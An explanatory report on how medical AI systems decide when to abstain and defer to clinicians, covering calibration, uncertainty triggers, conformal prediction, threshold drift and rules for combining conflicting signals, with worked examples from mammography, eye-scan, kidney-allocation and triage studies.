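The line through these points is the risk-coverage curve. Its shape depends on whether the system is less certain about the cases it gets wrong. If certainty were unrelated to accuracy, the selective risk would stay at about 6% at every coverage, and abstaining would only reduce the number of rulings. If the system made many confident errors, the risk could rise as coverage fell, because the errors would make up a larger share of the remaining cases.

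Both problems appeared in the heart-attack task. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the older learning-to-defer method to defer more patients, its deferral rate and its score fluctuated instead of rising steadily. They also tried the simplest approach, training 50 networks and deferring the patients on whom the networks disagreed. This could defer at most 60% of patients, because all 50 networks agreed on the other 40%, so it could not catch any errors among those patients.

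Selective risk is not very informative without coverage, since almost any system can be accurate on its 10 easiest cases. Two systems should therefore be compared at the same coverage, or over the whole curve. Even then, a simple error rate is a poor measure for screening because it counts misses and false alarms equally. Among 10,000 people with 100 cancers, a system that sends everyone home has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of only 1%, though it finds no cancer. The example test at the start of this report misses 10 cancers and raises 495 false alarms, an error rate of about 5%. With M = 100 and F = 5, its weighted errors total 3,475, against 10,000 for sending everyone home, so it does about a third of the harm despite making five times as many errors. Screening programmes need separate figures for misses and false alarms, or a total that weights them.

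### How should a test count abstentions?

Medical researchers have a similar problem with inconclusive results. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023), Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf describe a six-cell table that shows positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for people with and without the disease. They also describe "test yield", the medical term for coverage, which is the share of results that are either positive or negative.

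*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts for such a table. The study compared several ways of classifying 300 adnexal masses (growths in or near the ovaries) against laboratory examination after surgery. The patients were already due for surgery, so this is not screening, and about half of the masses were malignant. One method, the Simple Rules, looks for ultrasound features that suggest a benign or a malignant mass. It left 74 masses unclassified.

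| | Ruled malignant | Ruled benign | No ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 83 | 21 | 51 | 155 |
| Benign | 5 | 117 | 23 | 145 |

Coverage is 226 out of 300, or 75%, and selective risk is 26 out of 226, or 12%. The accuracy of the rules depends on what happens to the other 74 masses. The last row of the next table shows the case where an expert reviews these masses and does as well on them as the study's experts did on all 300. The expert would then correctly classify 48 of the 51 malignant masses and 19 of the 23 benign ones.

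| Treatment of the 74 abstentions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 79.8% (83 of 104) | 95.9% (117 of 122) | 88.5% (200 of 226) |
| Counted as errors | 53.5% (83 of 155) | 80.7% (117 of 145) | 66.7% (200 of 300) |
| Scored by the reviewer's decision (assumed) | 84.5% (131 of 155) | 93.8% (136 of 145) | 89.0% (267 of 300) |

Counting abstentions as errors gives the same result as assuming the reviewer is wrong every time. Dropping them gives the same sensitivity and specificity as assuming the reviewer does as well on the undecided masses as the rules did on the others. The second assumption is hard to justify, because the undecided cases are often the difficult ones. The rules left 33% of malignant masses undecided but only 16% of benign ones, so dropping the abstentions removes a third of the cancers from the test.

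How abstentions are counted can also reverse a ranking. Soccio and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5, a description of each mass. With the basic set of facts, it failed to choose between benign and malignant in 27 cases. If abstentions count as errors, ChatGPT is more accurate than the Simple Rules, at 73.3% against 66.7%. If abstentions are excluded, the Simple Rules are more accurate, at 88.5% against 80.6%. They are also more accurate if the expert assumed above decides the abstained cases, at 89% against about 81%, but they send the expert 74 cases, compared with 27 for ChatGPT.

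Dropping abstentions is nevertheless common. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of studies of CT scans of the coronary arteries excluded missing or inconclusive results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting such results as errors, an approach known as "intention to diagnose", so that a study does not overstate accuracy. Stahlmann and colleagues object that this can bias the estimates substantially, though it provides a lower bound. It also encourages developers to tune systems to guess instead of abstaining, because a guess can never score worse than an abstention and even a random one will often score better.

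A fair comparison is based on the final decision for every patient, including the reviewers' errors on the cases passed to them. It should include results on the same patients from the same system without the option to abstain and from clinicians working alone, as well as the number of cases the reviewers had to read. Some abstentions need separate treatment, such as those caused by image blur unrelated to the disease. The programme can usually repeat the image, and the result of the second image is the one to score.

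Accuracy alone can still mislead. The Simple Rules combined with the assumed expert reach 89.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 87.3% the study's experts reached when they judged all 300 masses. But the combination misses 24 cancers and raises 9 false alarms, while the experts alone missed 10 and raised 28. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the experts' errors do less than half as much harm as the combination's. Most of the difference comes from the 21 malignant masses that the rules classified as benign, which no reviewer would have seen.

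## How does a system detect that it should abstain?

The rule for abstaining compares the probability of disease, p, with two limits. To apply it, a system needs an accurate estimate of p and a way to detect when that estimate is unreliable.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs. Among women to whom a calibrated system gives a 2% chance of cancer, about 2 in 100 have it. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated because their probabilities are too extreme. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 90% to predictions that are correct only 70% of the time.

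A common repair is temperature scaling. In its last step, a network converts a raw number, z, into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides z by a constant, T:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the temperature T that best fits labelled cases the model did not train on. A logit of z = 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90 without scaling and 0.70 with T = 2.6. Scaling does not change how patients rank by probability, so the model gets no better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

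The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are correct, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low average calibration error can hide a serious fault in screening, where the decision to send a woman home may depend on whether her risk is above or below 1%. A system that put every woman's risk at 0.8% instead of 2%, as in the earlier example, would have a calibration error of only 0.012. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a system that gave every woman the average risk of her population would be perfectly calibrated but could not pick out anyone for recall.

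### Ambiguity and ignorance

Liu and colleagues call uncertainty that comes from noise in the data "aleatoric" and uncertainty about the model's own parameters "epistemic". More training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as that of a model trained without any images of breast implants, but not the aleatoric uncertainty of an ambiguous case.

The common triggers for abstaining respond to different problems.

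| Trigger | When the system abstains | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range of scores | The score lies between two limits | Ambiguity |
| Disagreement among runs | Repeated runs of the model give different results | Ignorance |
| Conformal prediction | The set of plausible diagnoses does not contain exactly one | Ambiguity, and ignorance only if it shows in the model's scores |
| Quality and completeness checks | The image is poor or a necessary value is missing | Ambiguity caused by missing evidence |
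| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The input is unlike the training examples | Ignorance |

### A middle range of scores

The simplest trigger for abstaining is a score between two limits. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) tested this trigger on patients with a form of macular degeneration that doctors treat with injections into the eye. Nearly all the patients had already had injections, so the study is about retreatment, not screening. The software, deepeye TPS, reads a three-dimensional scan of the retina and computes a disease activity score from 0 to 100. By default, it recommends an injection at 50 or above and "watch and wait" below that.

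The study used 429 scans from one German hospital. When the software and the treating doctor disagreed, senior specialists re-examined the case without seeing either decision, and their judgement became the reference. The researchers estimated how often patients with each score received an injection. The chance was 20% at a score of 33 and 80% at 64, so they withheld the software's ruling for scores between those two.

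They tested this policy on 412 scans, after removing 17 for which the decision depended on something other than disease activity, such as a patient's refusal of treatment.

| | Scans | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on every scan | 412 | 47 | 88.6% |
| Scores outside the withheld range | 323 | 25 | 92.3% |
| Scores in the withheld range | 89 | 22 | 75.3% |

Coverage was 78.4%. The error rate was about three times as high inside the range as outside it, so the score helped identify doubtful cases, but fewer than half of the errors were inside the range. Rothaus and colleagues give a more favourable count, with 36 of 61 errors inside the range. However, their count covers all 429 scans and includes 14 errors on scans they removed before testing the policy.

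In 20 of the 25 errors outside the range, an eye that needed an injection would not have received one. Limits of 20% and 80% are right only if a missed injection is as bad as an unnecessary one. If a missed injection is worse, the range should start at a lower score, which would catch some of the 20 cases but send more scans to a specialist.

The accuracy figures may be too high because the researchers chose the limits using the same patients on whom they tested them. The specialists also re-examined only 25 of the cases in which the software and the doctor had agreed, so the study would have missed most of the mistakes that both made. The specialists changed the decision in one of those 25 cases.

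### Disagreement among repeated runs

Another trigger is disagreement among several versions of a model, such as the 50 networks of Liu and colleagues, which had the same design but different random starting values. The less clearly the training data determine how to read a case, the more the networks' answers should vary. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times and switches off a random part of it each time.

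R-GCRED, an experimental system that estimates the risk of depression from interview transcripts or social-media posts, uses the method that needs less computation. A language model extracts quotations that support or contradict symptoms such as poor sleep, and a smaller network converts this evidence into a probability. The system runs the smaller network 30 times and abstains if the variance of the results exceeds 0.025. If half the runs give 0.3 and half give 0.7, the variance is 0.04 and the system abstains. If every run gives 0.5, the variance is zero, so this check does not make the system abstain, even though a probability of 0.5 favors neither outcome.

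R-GCRED also abstains if it has too little evidence about symptoms. In all, it abstained on 8.7% of cases, recommended follow-up screening in 22.9%, and recommended routine monitoring in 68.4%. Saidi and Almulla do not report how often the system would have been wrong on the abstained cases, so these figures do not show whether it abstained on the right people.

Saidi and Almulla report a calibration error of 0.038 with temperature scaling, compared with 0.102 without it. This is a large improvement, but the interview dataset contains only 189 people, and each round of testing used 20 of them to set the temperature. With so few people, chance alone could change the result by several hundredths. Several other results tables have "Expected" in their titles, so it is unclear whether their numbers are measurements. Saidi and Almulla tested the system only on existing datasets and do not claim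 that it is ready for clinical use.

The 2022 study by Liu and colleagues had already shown how this kind of trigger can fail. In the heart-attack task, the 50 networks agreed on 40% of patients. In two chest X-ray tasks, they chose the same diagnosis for every image, so a rule based on disagreement would never have triggered an abstention. Yet they still made mistakes, and a single network had an F1 score of 0.84 for fluid around the lungs and only 0.63 for a collapsed lung. The networks made the same mistakes because they had the same design and training images.

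Liu and colleagues trained a further network to decide which patients to defer, using the probabilities from 50 diagnostic networks and two measures of uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, this method had to defer 36% of patients to reach an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest, while the older method, which ignored uncertainty, had to defer 69%. The exact probabilities were therefore useful even though all 50 networks gave the same diagnosis.

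More computation does not always produce a better trigger for abstaining. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that used AI confidence to divide the reading of more than 40,000 breast examinations between software and radiologists. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, simple measures of uncertainty separated the AI's stronger and weaker cases at least as well as those that needed more computation.

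### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three possible results of an eye scan (healthy, early disease and advanced disease), and the set should contain the correct result for at least 80% of patients.

1. Take nine patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on. For each, subtract the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high value means a bad prediction.
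2. Sort the nine values: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85.
3. Take the eighth value, 0.60, as the cut-off. A tenth patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so there is an 80% chance that their value is no higher than 0.60.
4. For each new patient, keep every diagnosis whose value is at most 0.60, i.e. whose probability is at least 0.40.

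| Patient | Healthy | Early disease | Advanced disease | Set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Healthy | Ruling |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Healthy, early disease | Abstention |
| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Empty | Abstention |

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But the 80% is an average over all patients, so the error rate among those who receive a ruling may be higher than 20%. In screening, the average can be almost meaningless, because a system that gives every woman the set "healthy" is right about 99% of the time.

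Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a page about the Harvard group's 2026 preprint, describes StratCP, a method that controls the error rate among the patients on whom the model acts. The user sets a limit on that rate, such as 5%. StratCP compares each new patient's score with the scores of labelled patients and selects cases so that the expected share of wrong predictions among them stays within the limit. If it selects 200 patients under a 5% limit, it should be wrong about 10 of them at most, on average over many such groups.

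StratCP defers the other patients to a reviewer, with a set of possible diagnoses for each. These cases are harder than average, so StratCP calibrates the sets only on labelled patients whom it would also have deferred. The sets should then contain the true diagnosis for, say, 95% of the deferred patients.

In one test, the task was to find brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene. With a 5% error limit, StratCP was wrong in 4.6% of the cases it selected as having the mutation, while standard conformal prediction was wrong in 9.6%. In another test, with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients, about 119 compared with about 98 for the standard method.

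These were not screening tests. If the guarded action is returning a woman to routine screening, a 5% error budget offers no protection, since a system could send every woman home and still meet it. A screening programme would need a budget well below 1%, and a large set of labelled images, including many with cancer, to check that the system stayed within it.

### Poor images and missing data

A system can also check its inputs before it produces a score. It can measure the sharpness of an image or look for a missing laboratory result, then request a clearer image or the missing result if needed.

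The number of errors such checks would prevent is harder to estimate. Rothaus and colleagues removed 19 of their 412 scans: 12 with poor image quality, six that needed comparison with an earlier scan, and one that needed more of the patient's history. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.9%. But the specialists had identified these problems while examining disagreements, so the software had been wrong on all 19. A quality check in a clinic could not single out the scans the software was going to misread, so it would also reject poor scans that the software could read correctly. Some patients may never produce an image that passes the check.

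### Unfamiliar inputs

A model with two possible answers, "benign" and "malignant", has to divide 100% between them even if the image does not show a breast. It may give 99% to one of them, so abstaining only on mid-range scores will not reliably exclude such an image. A separate detector can compare the new image with the training examples, usually by converting each image into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. The system abstains if the new image is too far from all the examples.

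*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* shows why such a check is needed. The researchers tested four medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. When they corrupted the images or the text, or paired an image with the wrong text, the models gave confident but incorrect answers.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also miss cases they should flag. A small tumour of a rare type changes only a tiny part of a mammogram, so the whole image may still look familiar. A harmless label in the corner may increase the image's measured distance from the training data more than the tumour does.

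### Why do confident errors escape?

The triggers in the table can miss a confident error, which is a wrong ruling with a score far from the range in which the system abstains. The first three triggers depend on the model's own output. If the model has learned to treat a certain kind of tumour as normal tissue, it can give a low score on every run, and the conformal set can contain only "healthy". The other two check the input, but a model can also misclassify a sharp, complete and familiar image.

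AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a case from the Dutch study. A 52-year-old woman had calcifications in her right breast. One radiologist scored the breast as normal and another as suspicious, and she was recalled after arbitration. The diagnosis was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI would not have recalled her, and its uncertainty was low enough that the researchers' method classed the prediction as certain.

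Widening the abstention range catches some confident errors, but it also withholds more correct rulings. In the macular degeneration study, the software gave a score of 21 to an eye that needed an injection, because it detected the fluid in the retina but gave it too little weight. To catch that case, the system would have had to withhold every ruling with a score from 21 to 32, and most rulings on low scores were correct.

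The extra network in the 2022 study reduced the problem because it had learned from labelled examples which patterns of probabilities went with errors. It can learn this only for the kinds of error in its training data. To find other kinds, a programme needs evidence from outside the model, such as a second human reading or checks on a random sample of confident rulings.

Confident errors can also mislead a radiologist who uses AI only as advice. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography framework presented at RSNA's conference in late 2026. The framework shows radiologists whether a positive or negative AI prediction is reliable, and in an uncertain zone it suggests they rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with the framework (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without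 AI.

This is a conference result, and it is weak evidence about ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the radiologists' normal results were correct, which suggests that about half of the test cases had cancer. If 1% of the people screened had cancer, more than 99% of normal results would typically be correct at the same sensitivity. Hall also reports no statistically significant differences in specificity, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger studies in more diverse populations.

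### Why do thresholds go stale?

A threshold is set for a particular population and type of equipment. In the macular degeneration study, a score of 33 meant a 20% chance of an injection, and about 36% of scans led to one. Suppose another clinic sees more severe cases, and 60% of its scans lead to an injection. If the software still scores eyes that need an injection and eyes that don't as it did in the study, a score of 33 now means a chance of about 40%. Patients just below the threshold would still be told to wait, although their chance of needing an injection had doubled.

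A new scanner can cause the same problem by changing the scores themselves. If it makes fluid look fainter and lowers every score by 10 points, a scan that would have scored 40 now scores 30. The software then returns "watch and wait" instead of abstaining. The number of abstentions may hardly change, since other scans drop into the abstention range from above, so a clinic that monitors only this number may not notice.

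Conformal methods have the same weakness, because their guarantees depend on new patients resembling the labelled ones. Zitnik Lab therefore specifies labelled data from the place where the model will be used. The macular degeneration study and the Dutch mammography study each used one type or make of scanner at a single centre, so neither shows whether its thresholds would work elsewhere.

The remedy is to recalibrate on local cases, as researchers did in the British test of Google's mammography system. Recalibration can be slow in breast screening because a missed cancer may not be found until the next visit, two years later.

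### Who should set the threshold?

It makes sense to keep the model's estimate separate from the threshold, because the consequences of errors and the number of available reviewers differ between institutions. R-GCRED, for example, weights a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, so it recommends follow-up screening above a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. At the mammography example's ratio of 20 to 1, the threshold would be about 5%. A clinic could make this change without retraining the model if the probabilities are calibrated.

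In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) argues that separating the model from the decision policy makes a system more accountable. The model assigns probabilities to "yes", "no" and "to be decided", and the policy converts them into a ruling. For every case, the system records the model version, probabilities, threshold and result. If the number of wrong approvals rises, an auditor can see whether the model or the policy changed. This is much harder if the threshold is hidden inside the model.

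The design does not make the estimates reliable. Chandrasekaran, who works for the company Simple Machine Mind, tested the model on pairs of general English sentences, not on medical cases. Of 14,064 examples whose correct answer was "to be decided", the model labeled 2,872 (about 20%) "yes" or "no". He warns that users must recheck calibration after changing the threshold or moving the model to a new field.

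Another risk of letting each institution choose its own threshold is that a hospital short of radiologists may narrow the abstention range to reduce their workload. Recording the threshold at least makes such a change visible. The hospital should also test a new threshold before using it. Rothaus and colleagues found that a threshold of 48.75 fitted their patients slightly better than the manufacturer's 50, but they advised against changing it without independent validation.

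## What should a system do when its signals conflict?

Suppose two AI models read the same mammogram, and each gives a probability of cancer. The average is 0.5 whether they give 0.95 and 0.05 or both give 0.5. The first case is a signal conflict because the models support opposite rulings. In the second, the evidence is insufficient because neither model supports a ruling.

A system that stores only the average cannot distinguish these cases. Also storing the gap between the two scores would be enough, since the gap is 0.90 in the first case and zero in the second.

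### Conflict and insufficiency

The two cases need different responses. If the evidence is insufficient, a sharper image or a further test may resolve the uncertainty. If two models give scores of 0.95 and 0.05, at least one of them is badly wrong about this woman, and someone has to find out which. One model may have been given another patient's image, for example, or may have been trained on few images of dense breasts.

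*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction between insufficient and conflicting evidence for software that checks factual claims. Searching for more evidence can fix insufficiency but not conflict, because conflict doesn't come from missing evidence. The distinction is less sharp in medicine, where a biopsy can show which of two conflicting mammogram readings is right. But the new test has to be of a different kind, since a third model of the same type may repeat one of the first two answers.

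Software can also mistakenly record a conflict as insufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to judge the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model had the right passage and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered the verdict "supported". A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

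The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence did settle, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the safety rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. On one of the three datasets, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points. A team that saw only the final answer might have spent money on a better search engine, which would have corrected none of the 33.

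### Four combining rules

A system with several signals needs a rule that turns them into one ruling. Four simple ones are:

- Any denial wins: the system denies if at least one signal does.
- Any approval wins: the system proceeds if at least one signal does.
- Unanimity or abstain: the system rules only if every signal supports the same ruling.
- Ranked order: the system follows the highest-ranked signal that gives a ruling.

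The next table applies these rules to six women. The signals are rulings from a radiologist and an AI, and the radiologist's ranks first. The guarded action is a return to routine screening. The first two rules ignore a missing ruling unless both are missing.

| Radiologist | AI | Any denial wins | Any approval wins | Unanimity or abstain | Ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
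| Proceed | Deny | Deny | Proceed | Abstain | Proceed |
| Deny | Proceed | Deny | Proceed | Abstain | Deny |
| Proceed | No ruling | Proceed | Proceed | Abstain | Proceed |
| No ruling | Deny | Deny | Deny | Abstain | Deny |
| No ruling | No ruling | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

To compare the errors each rule produces, suppose the radiologist and the AI each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, always give a ruling, and err independently. Among 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. The last column uses the penalties from the earlier example (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review) and assumes the reviewer is always right.

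| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any denial wins | 4 | 965 | 0 | 5,225 |
| Any approval wins | 36 | 25 | 0 | 3,725 |
| Ranked order | 20 | 495 | 0 | 4,475 |
| Unanimity or abstain | 4 | 25 | 973 | 1,498 |

The "any denial wins" rule produces more false alarms with each added signal. With five such signals, the programme would recall about 23% of healthy women. The "any approval wins" rule leads to misses, because one mistaken signal is enough to send a woman home. Even when a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, this second rule has the lower weighted error total here, because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

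A system that ranks its signals repeats the errors of the top one. In this example the AI contributes nothing, because the radiologist always gives a ruling. Ranking makes more sense when the top signal is much more accurate than the others, such as a biopsy ranked above an image.

"Unanimity or abstain" has the lowest total but sends 973 women, nearly a tenth, to a reviewer. If the reviewer missed 20% of the cancers in that group and wrongly recalled 5% of the healthy women, the total would rise to about 2,370, still the lowest. A programme that cannot review that many women would have to combine this rule with one of the others.

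### A precedent from access control

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for longer. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, describes how software decides whether a user may do something, such as open a patient's file. Each rule returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means the rule does not concern the request. Indeterminate means the software could not evaluate the rule, perhaps because a value was missing or a database did not respond. Version 3.0 also records whether the failed rule could have returned Permit, Deny or either.

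Suppose a drug-renewal system has two rules. One permits a renewal if the patient's answers raise no concern, and the other denies it if the last kidney test was below a limit. In XACML, the first two combining rules in the list above are named "deny-overrides" and "permit-overrides".

| Patient's answers | Kidney test | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Normal (NotApplicable) | Permit | Permit |
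| Permit | Below the limit (Deny) | Deny | Permit |
| Permit | Missing (Indeterminate) | Indeterminate | Permit |

In the third row, deny-overrides does not release the drug, because the missing test could have led to a denial. This is more careful than the simple "any denial wins" rule, under which a woman was sent home when the AI had given no ruling. The software can also report which value was missing, so the system can request it.

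Neither combining rule returns Indeterminate for the conflict in the second row. The chosen rule settles it, so Indeterminate means only that the software could not find something out. A clinical system could similarly use one code for signals that disagree and another for a missing signal.

The access-control precedent only partly fits clinical screening. A Deny in access control is right by definition, because the policy determines who may open the file, but a suspicious AI score is only evidence and may be wrong. Deny-overrides therefore works better for firm conditions, such as Utah's ban on renewing controlled substances through the AI, than for a model's score. A system can apply the firm conditions first and require unanimity only among the signals that can be wrong.

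XACML's other limit is that it does not provide a reviewer. A program that enforces its rulings can be "deny-biased", meaning it refuses everything except a Permit, so an Indeterminate result has the same effect as a denial. That may be acceptable for a file that the user can request again in a minute, but a patient who needs an anti-clotting drug would be in the same position as the woman whose request lapsed in the queue.

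### How often do signals conflict?

The best figures on this come from organ allocation, which tests the same design outside screening. In the United States, patients receive offers of a deceased donor's kidney in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while they consider the offers, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. The organisation placing a kidney can offer it out of order if it expects many refusals, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

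In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends whether to offer a kidney in the normal order or out of order. Two models each estimate the probability that one of the first 100 candidates on the list will accept the kidney, with a 99% confidence interval. The penalty is 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for taking an easily placed one out of order. The two options therefore have equal expected penalties when the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

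A model certifies the normal order if its whole interval is above 2/3, and the out-of-order course if its whole interval is below 2/3. Otherwise it abstains. For one group of kidneys, the first model abstained because its interval, 0.557 to 0.786, included 2/3.

The researchers tested the models on 21,574 kidneys whose fate they knew.

| Result from the two models | Kidneys | Share | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
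| Both certified the same action | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| One certified, the other abstained | 3,060 | 14.2% | About 58% |
| Both abstained | 1,043 | 4.8% | No ruling |
| They certified opposite actions | 350 | 1.6% | No ruling |

Under the strict policy, in which both models must certify the same action, the system resolved 79.36% of the kidneys and referred 4,453. Only 350 of these referrals, about 8%, came from a conflict. When both models certified an action, they agreed 98.0% of the time. Most referrals came from kidneys on which at least one model abstained, so a better way of resolving conflicts would have prevented few of them. More data on unusual kidneys might have helped more, because in two-thirds of the cases that only the first model certified, none of the second model's usable rules covered the kidney.

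The study's main, looser policy let one model decide when the other abstained. This raised the share of resolved kidneys to 93.5%, but only about 58% of the additional rulings were correct. A more complex comparison model was right on about 66% of the same kidneys. One model's abstention was therefore a sign that the case was hard, which the looser policy did not take into account.

Pollack and colleagues also used the complex model in place of a human reviewer, so the study does not show how well people would decide the referred cases. A ruling counted as correct if it matched what had happened to the kidney, even if the kidney had been refused by mistake.

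### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening outside the United States often applies "unanimity or abstain" to human readers. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a panel decides. Some services also arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall, even when both agree. Among the five British services that tested Google's system, arbitration covered 2.7% to 3.9% of women at the three that arbitrated only disagreements, and 5.6% and 12.1% at the two that arbitrated all recalls.

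An AI can replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with the past cases from the five services. In the simulation, two human readers still read a woman's images if the AI could not process them.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
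| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total workload, in equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The totals imply that the researchers counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration reading took as long as about 25 ordinary ones. However, some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI would save radiographers' time but take up more of the radiologists' time.

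Cancer detection rose from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. Together, a person and the AI found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that two people had found, 35 of them in the study's higher-risk group. The study simulated the use of a Google product, and Google researchers were among its authors. It did not examine how the AI's opinion would influence the people who arbitrate.

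The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites in London without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold with data from around 2016, and by the winter of 2023–24 that threshold was no longer suitable. At one of the two services involved, the AI would have recalled 12.3% of women, compared with 5.3% for the first human reader. The two therefore disagreed about at least 70 of every 1,000 women, and each disagreement would have needed arbitration. Since 2016, the human readers had become more selective and the services had acquired newer scanners. In the earlier data, one such scanner had raised the AI's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%.

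After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. The AI's recall rate at one service fell to 10%, still more than twice the first reader's 4.7% and well outside the target of at most two percentage points above the first reader's rate. At the other service, the AI's rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader. A slightly wrong threshold for a single model can therefore overload arbitration when that model is one of two readers.

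PRAIM and the Swedish MASAI trial have used AI in live screening, but in other roles. Britain's EDITH trial, which is due to include almost 700,000 women, is under way.

### When the clinician is one of the signals

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three proposals for handling a dispute between a clinician and an AI. The clinician can defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second clinician. The first two proposals rank either the AI or the clinician above the other, and the third is a form of arbitration.

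They test the proposals on an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of an anti-clotting drug because this worked best for similar patients. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding after bad experiences with such drugs. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question.

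The AI draws on the experience of many similar patients but may have no record of what this patient told the doctor, so the two recommendations rest partly on different information. Either deferring to the AI or overruling it would discard some of that information. A second clinician could break the tie, but would still have to guess how much risk of bleeding the patient is willing to accept. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should first establish what kind of disagreement they have, and that both sides may be wrong or partly right.

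This objection is stronger for treatment than for reading mammograms. A woman either has cancer or does not, so an arbitrator can be right or wrong about it. If the dispute is about which risk to accept, the system should refer it to the patient and the doctor instead of looking for a more accurate signal.

### Why is agreement weak evidence?

The example with 10,000 women assumed that the radiologist and the AI make their errors independently. Each misses 20 of the 100 cancers, including 4 that both miss. If their errors overlapped more, so that both missed the same 12, each would still have a sensitivity of 80%. But under "unanimity or abstain", they would agree to send home 12 women with cancer instead of 4, and they would disagree on 16 cancers instead of 32. A programme that monitored only disagreements would appear to have improved, although it was missing three times as many cancers.

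In the Dutch case described earlier, only one of the two radiologists found the woman's breast suspicious, and the AI would not have recalled her. If the AI had replaced that radiologist, it would have agreed with the other one and nobody would have arbitrated.

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) used language models to sort 300 messages from patients to an online doctor into four levels of urgency, from self-care to emergency. They then simulated a system that accepted a label if two models agreed and otherwise escalated the message to a person.

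Across five pairs of models, the system escalated 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages. When the models agreed, the label was right only 53.8% to 59.9% of the time. With the best pair, the system accepted 192 messages without review and mislabeled about 77 of them. Agreement on self-care was reliable, but when two models agreed that a clinician should review a message urgently, they were right only about one time in four. A single agreement threshold for all labels would therefore be a mistake.

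The models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may do better. Two researchers assigned the correct labels using a written guideline, and no clinician checked them, so some apparent errors may be reasonable answers. The set contained only 26 emergencies.

A simulation of literature screening, in which reviewers pick out relevant studies by title and abstract, shows that shared errors can also prevent the usual warnings. In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues used records from 100 medical reviews to test a system that combined one human screener with a model that could include a study, exclude it or postpone the decision.

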